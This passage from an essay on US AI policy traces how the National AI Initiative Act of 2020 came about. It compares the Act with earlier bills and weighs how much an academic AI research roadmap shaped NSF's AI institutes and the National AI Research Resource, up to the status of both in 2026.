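Congress passed the Act as part of the annual defense bill, which President Trump vetoed. The House overrode the veto by 322 to 87 on December 28, 2020, and the Senate by 81 to 13 on New Year's Day, according to Inside Global Tech's *Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act Signal the Importance of AI* (2021). The Act created a National AI Initiative that will run until January 2031. The United States Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020) contains its main provisions:

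- a coordinating office under the White House science office, and a committee of agencies that must write a national AI plan and update it at least every three years;
- an advisory committee of outside experts, which the secretary of commerce appoints;
- a program of AI research institutes under NSF, with power for other agencies to fund institutes too;
- a 12-member task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a system that would give researchers and students computing power, data and technical help;
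- authorized funding for AI research of $868 million for NSF in fiscal 2021, rising to $1.06 billion in 2025, and of $200 million for the Department of Energy, rising to $262 million.

Over five years, those sums total about $4.8 billion for NSF and $1.15 billion for the Department of Energy. They are authorizations, which permit spending up to a stated amount. Congress must pass a separate appropriation to provide the money.

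The Act directs NSF to fund "the planning, establishment, and support of a network of Institutes". Each award lasts five years, and an institute can apply for five more. The Act does not specify how large an institute should be. The first institutes dated from August 2020, so Congress was giving legal backing to an existing program. It reserved no money for the institutes, which are "subject to the availability of funds". The NSF authorization is in a separate section of the Act, on AI research and education.

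### The bills of 2019

Three earlier bills led up to the Act, and each had sponsors from both parties.

| | GrAITR Act (H.R. 2202) | Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (S. 1558) | National AI Initiative Act (H.R. 6216) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced | April 10, 2019 | May 21, 2019 | March 12, 2020 |
| Main sponsors | Dan Lipinski, Tom Reed | Martin Heinrich, Rob Portman, Brian Schatz | Eddie Bernice Johnson, Frank Lucas |
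| Latest roadmap text then public | Summary | Full draft | Final text |
| Proposed funding | $1.6 billion | Up to $2.2 billion over five years | About $6.3 billion over five years |

Lipinski and Reed introduced the Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research (GrAITR) bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 2202* (2019), four weeks after the CCC posted the roadmap's summary. The $1.6 billion figure comes from Lipinski's announcement, reprinted in Hanania's *Lipinski Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Bolster U.S. Leadership in AI Research* (2019). But the bill was modeled on the National Quantum Initiative Act, according to *White House Releases Updated Strategic Plan for AI R&D* (2019), an update from the Washington lobbying firm Lewis-Burke Associates. That act became law in December 2018, before two of the roadmap's three workshops took place.

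The quantum law explains the outline of the 2019 bills better than the roadmap does. Both bills would have created a national coordination office and an outside advisory committee, and both recommended funding levels for NSF, the Department of Energy and the federal standards agency, according to AIP's *Growing Artificial Intelligence Through Research Act*. Congress kept this outline in the Initiative Act. Gil and Selman had not asked for a new office to coordinate agencies.

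The U.S. Senate's bill *S. 1558* (2019) came eight days after the CCC released the full draft of the roadmap, and its research centers were the closest in size to the roadmap's. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act* (2019), the text on Heinrich's website, would have NSF set up as many as five centers. Each would receive $20 million a year for five years and could apply for five more years. At least one would work on bringing AI into schools, and at least one would be at a college or university serving minority students. The Department of Energy could fund up to five other centers, which would give outside researchers access to computing.

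A Senate center would have had five times the yearly budget of NSF's largest institute but only a fifth of what Gil and Selman wanted. The senators could have known the larger figure, because Gil and Selman had put it in slides dated May 2, 2019, along with staff numbers for each center. None of those numbers is in the bill. Lewis-Burke called the Senate bill a companion to Lipinski's with "minor modifications", so the senators probably started from his text. That text may well have proposed similar centers a month before the full draft came out.

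### The House bill that became the Act

Johnson, who chaired the House science committee, and Lucas, its senior Republican, introduced H.R. 6216 seven months after the final roadmap. The Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2021* (2020) shows that H.R. 6216 was part of the House defense bill by July 20, 2020.

The sponsors' announcement of the bill does not mention the roadmap, the CCC, AAAI, Gil or Selman, and neither does the bill or the Act. In the announcement, the House Science Committee's *Chairwoman Johnson and Ranking Member Lucas Introduce National Artificial* (2020), Johnson thanked "the many stakeholders who advised us", and Lucas mentioned "broad input from stakeholders and federal agencies".

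The Computing Research Association's statement, dated the next day, is more specific. The association had an interest in showing that the CCC's work mattered, but it was addressing people who knew what advice they had used, and the committee's Democrats posted the statement on their website. The statement is therefore good evidence that the committee received advice from the roadmap's organizers. However, the association did not name the roadmap or identify any provision that came from it.

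Gil and Selman made a more limited claim when they endorsed the bill in July 2020. In AAAI's *Statement on the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020*, they cited "a recent study co-sponsored by AAAI" that had identified the need for a national AI research infrastructure. They called the bill "the right framework" for building one, but did not say that their study had shaped the legislation.

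The committee had many other advisers. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 6216, National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (2020) lists 15 endorsers, including AAAI, the Computing Research Association, Amazon's cloud business, IBM and Carnegie Mellon University. ASME's *Letter in Support of National AI Research Initiative*, a later coalition letter that AAAI signed, praised the sponsors for consulting industry, universities, civil society and government. AAAI and the Computing Research Association also signed a letter, posted by the American Statistical Association, urging Congress to keep the Act in the defense bill. The roadmap's backers thus helped lobby for the Act, regardless of what the roadmap contributed to its text.

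### Where the provisions came from

The Act's NSF funding figure almost certainly came from NSF. In its fiscal 2021 budget request, NSF asked for $868.09 million for AI, up from $465 million in 2019. Ambrose (2020) reported the request in *FY21 Budget Request* on February 19, three weeks before Johnson and Lucas introduced the *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2020). Their bill authorized $868 million for 2021 and 5 percent more in each later year, and Congress put the same figures in the Act. For the first year, lawmakers authorized no more than the Trump administration had already requested. A single center on the roadmap's scale would have used more than a tenth of that amount.

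NSF's program was also the closest model for the institutes. The bill used the program's name, National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes, five months after NSF's first solicitation. It allowed an institute to focus either on one sector, such as agriculture or education, or on a "cross-cutting challenge" such as trustworthiness. Gil and Selman had made a similar division, but between two kinds of institution. NSF had already put both kinds of subject into one program, as the bill did.

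The bill was further from the roadmap than the Senate's had been on funding for each center. The Senate bill would have given each center $20 million a year, but Johnson and Lucas set no amount and let the agencies decide how large an institute should be. If the final roadmap had persuaded the committee that the country needed much larger centers, the committee would more likely have raised that amount than dropped it.

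The roadmap's influence is easier to see in smaller provisions, such as those addressing the shortage of engineers at universities, which the roadmap had stressed. The bill required NSF to let applicants budget for "software engineering support", and it let institutes provide such support to other researchers. Both provisions are in the Act, and the 2019 Senate bill has nothing like them. They are fairly unusual in a research law, and they appeared after the final roadmap, in the bill for which the Computing Research Association had thanked the committee. The roadmap is a plausible source, although permission to budget for engineers is far less than the 200 engineers it proposed for every center.

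The bill's list of problems also resembles the roadmap's. The bill said that researchers had "limited access to many high-quality datasets, computing resources, or real-world testing environments", that existing funding was too weak to support large collaborations across disciplines, and that the field was failing to retain researchers. AAAI had raised most of these problems in its October 2018 comments, so the committee could have heard them from the same people without reading the roadmap.

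The Act went further than the bill to keep professors in universities, adding a program to help universities recruit and retain AI faculty that pays new recruits' salaries for up to three years. This fits the roadmap's concern about losing professors to companies, but Congress restricted the grants mainly to minority-serving institutions, universities below the top research tier and those in states that receive little NSF money. The program was meant to spread researchers out, whereas Gil and Selman's centers would have gathered them in a few large groups. The Act also directs NSF to hold prize competitions "as appropriate", although both AAAI and the roadmap had expressed doubts about such contests.

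A commentary from the Washington think tank CNAS (2020) describes "painstaking negotiations" over the Act. Because so many people were involved, a few provisions that fit the roadmap do not show that it guided the whole Act.

### The National Security Commission on AI

The roadmap could also have reached Congress through the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had set up in an earlier defense act. The commission's released records include Gil and Selman's January 2019 town hall slides, the March summary and the May slides. The commission therefore had the roadmap's main proposals, with their cost, months before the final text appeared.

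The presence of the slides in the commission's records is weak evidence that the commission used them. The records also contain Kurose's June 2019 presentation on NSF's planned institutes. Commissioners who came to favor a network of institutes could have taken the idea from either presentation, and the version Congress enacted is closer to Kurose's.

### Who proposed the NAIRR?

The NAIRR resembles the roadmap's open platforms, but it did not enter the Act through the roadmap. The original H.R. 6216 did not include it and only required the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to study how much computing AI research would need.

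The task force came from a separate bill that Representatives Anna Eshoo, Anthony Gonzalez and Mikie Sherrill introduced on June 4, 2020. *Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Create National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force* (Tiedrich and Yoon, 2020) describes a task force that would plan "a national research cloud for AI", with computing and large datasets for researchers. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI Legislation in 2020* lists a similar Senate bill for a "national cloud computing system". Congress then assigned the planning to a task force under the Initiative Act.

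These details fit better with a rival explanation, the campaign that Stanford University led in 2020 for a national research cloud. Eshoo, whose district included Stanford, introduced her bill that same year and used the campaign's term. The roadmap's term was "open AI platforms", and Gil and Selman treated cloud computing as one resource among many.

They had still proposed much of this earlier. At the January 2019 town hall they asked for a shared platform with data repositories, cloud computing and environments for repeating experiments. Their March summary called for "AI-ready" resources. The Act defines the NAIRR as computing power combined with "artificial intelligence-ready" data, educational tools and user support. The roadmap's version also included robots, instrumented buildings and the Open Knowledge Network. Congress asked for a plan covering only computing and data, the more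 conventional part, which other people were also requesting.

Fei-Fei Li, a leader of the Stanford campaign, had also co-chaired the roadmap's workshop on machine learning. Discussions at the workshops may have influenced the campaign, but that would make the roadmap at most an indirect source of the NAIRR.

### The Act and the NAIRR in 2026

The Act authorized sums for NSF and the Department of Energy only through fiscal 2025. Authorization did not guarantee any money, so in July 2021 a coalition of organizations asked the appropriations committees for "full funding" of the Act's programs in a letter published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2021). By January 2026 the National Taxpayers Union Foundation's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) was urging a House subcommittee to reauthorize the Act.

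The lapse did not end the programs, because Congress can appropriate money without a current authorization. The legal basis for the institutes has no separate expiry date. A smaller part of the Act, a trial of fast NSF grants that began with AI, reached the end of its five years in January 2026. NSF could then choose whether to continue it.

In spring 2026, the NAIRR was still a pilot. NSF launched it in January 2024 under President Biden's 2023 executive order, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Renew Their Push to Codify NAIRR*. Members of Congress first tried to make it permanent in July 2023 with the CREATE AI Act. Heinrich, a sponsor of the 2019 Senate bill, reintroduced the CREATE AI Act with three other senators on April 29, 2026. The House science committee has approved it 29–0, according to MacKenzie's *CREATE AI Act Passes House Committee*. UIDP, a group that connects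 universities with companies, reported that a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would also write the NAIRR into law.

A permanent NAIRR would still need money. The Computing Research Association's *CREATE AI Act, Which Establishes NAIRR, Reintroduced* (2025) warned that without new appropriations NSF would have to pay for NAIRR from its existing budget, and that private donations were unlikely to fill the gap. It asked whether running the program on those terms would be "prudent".
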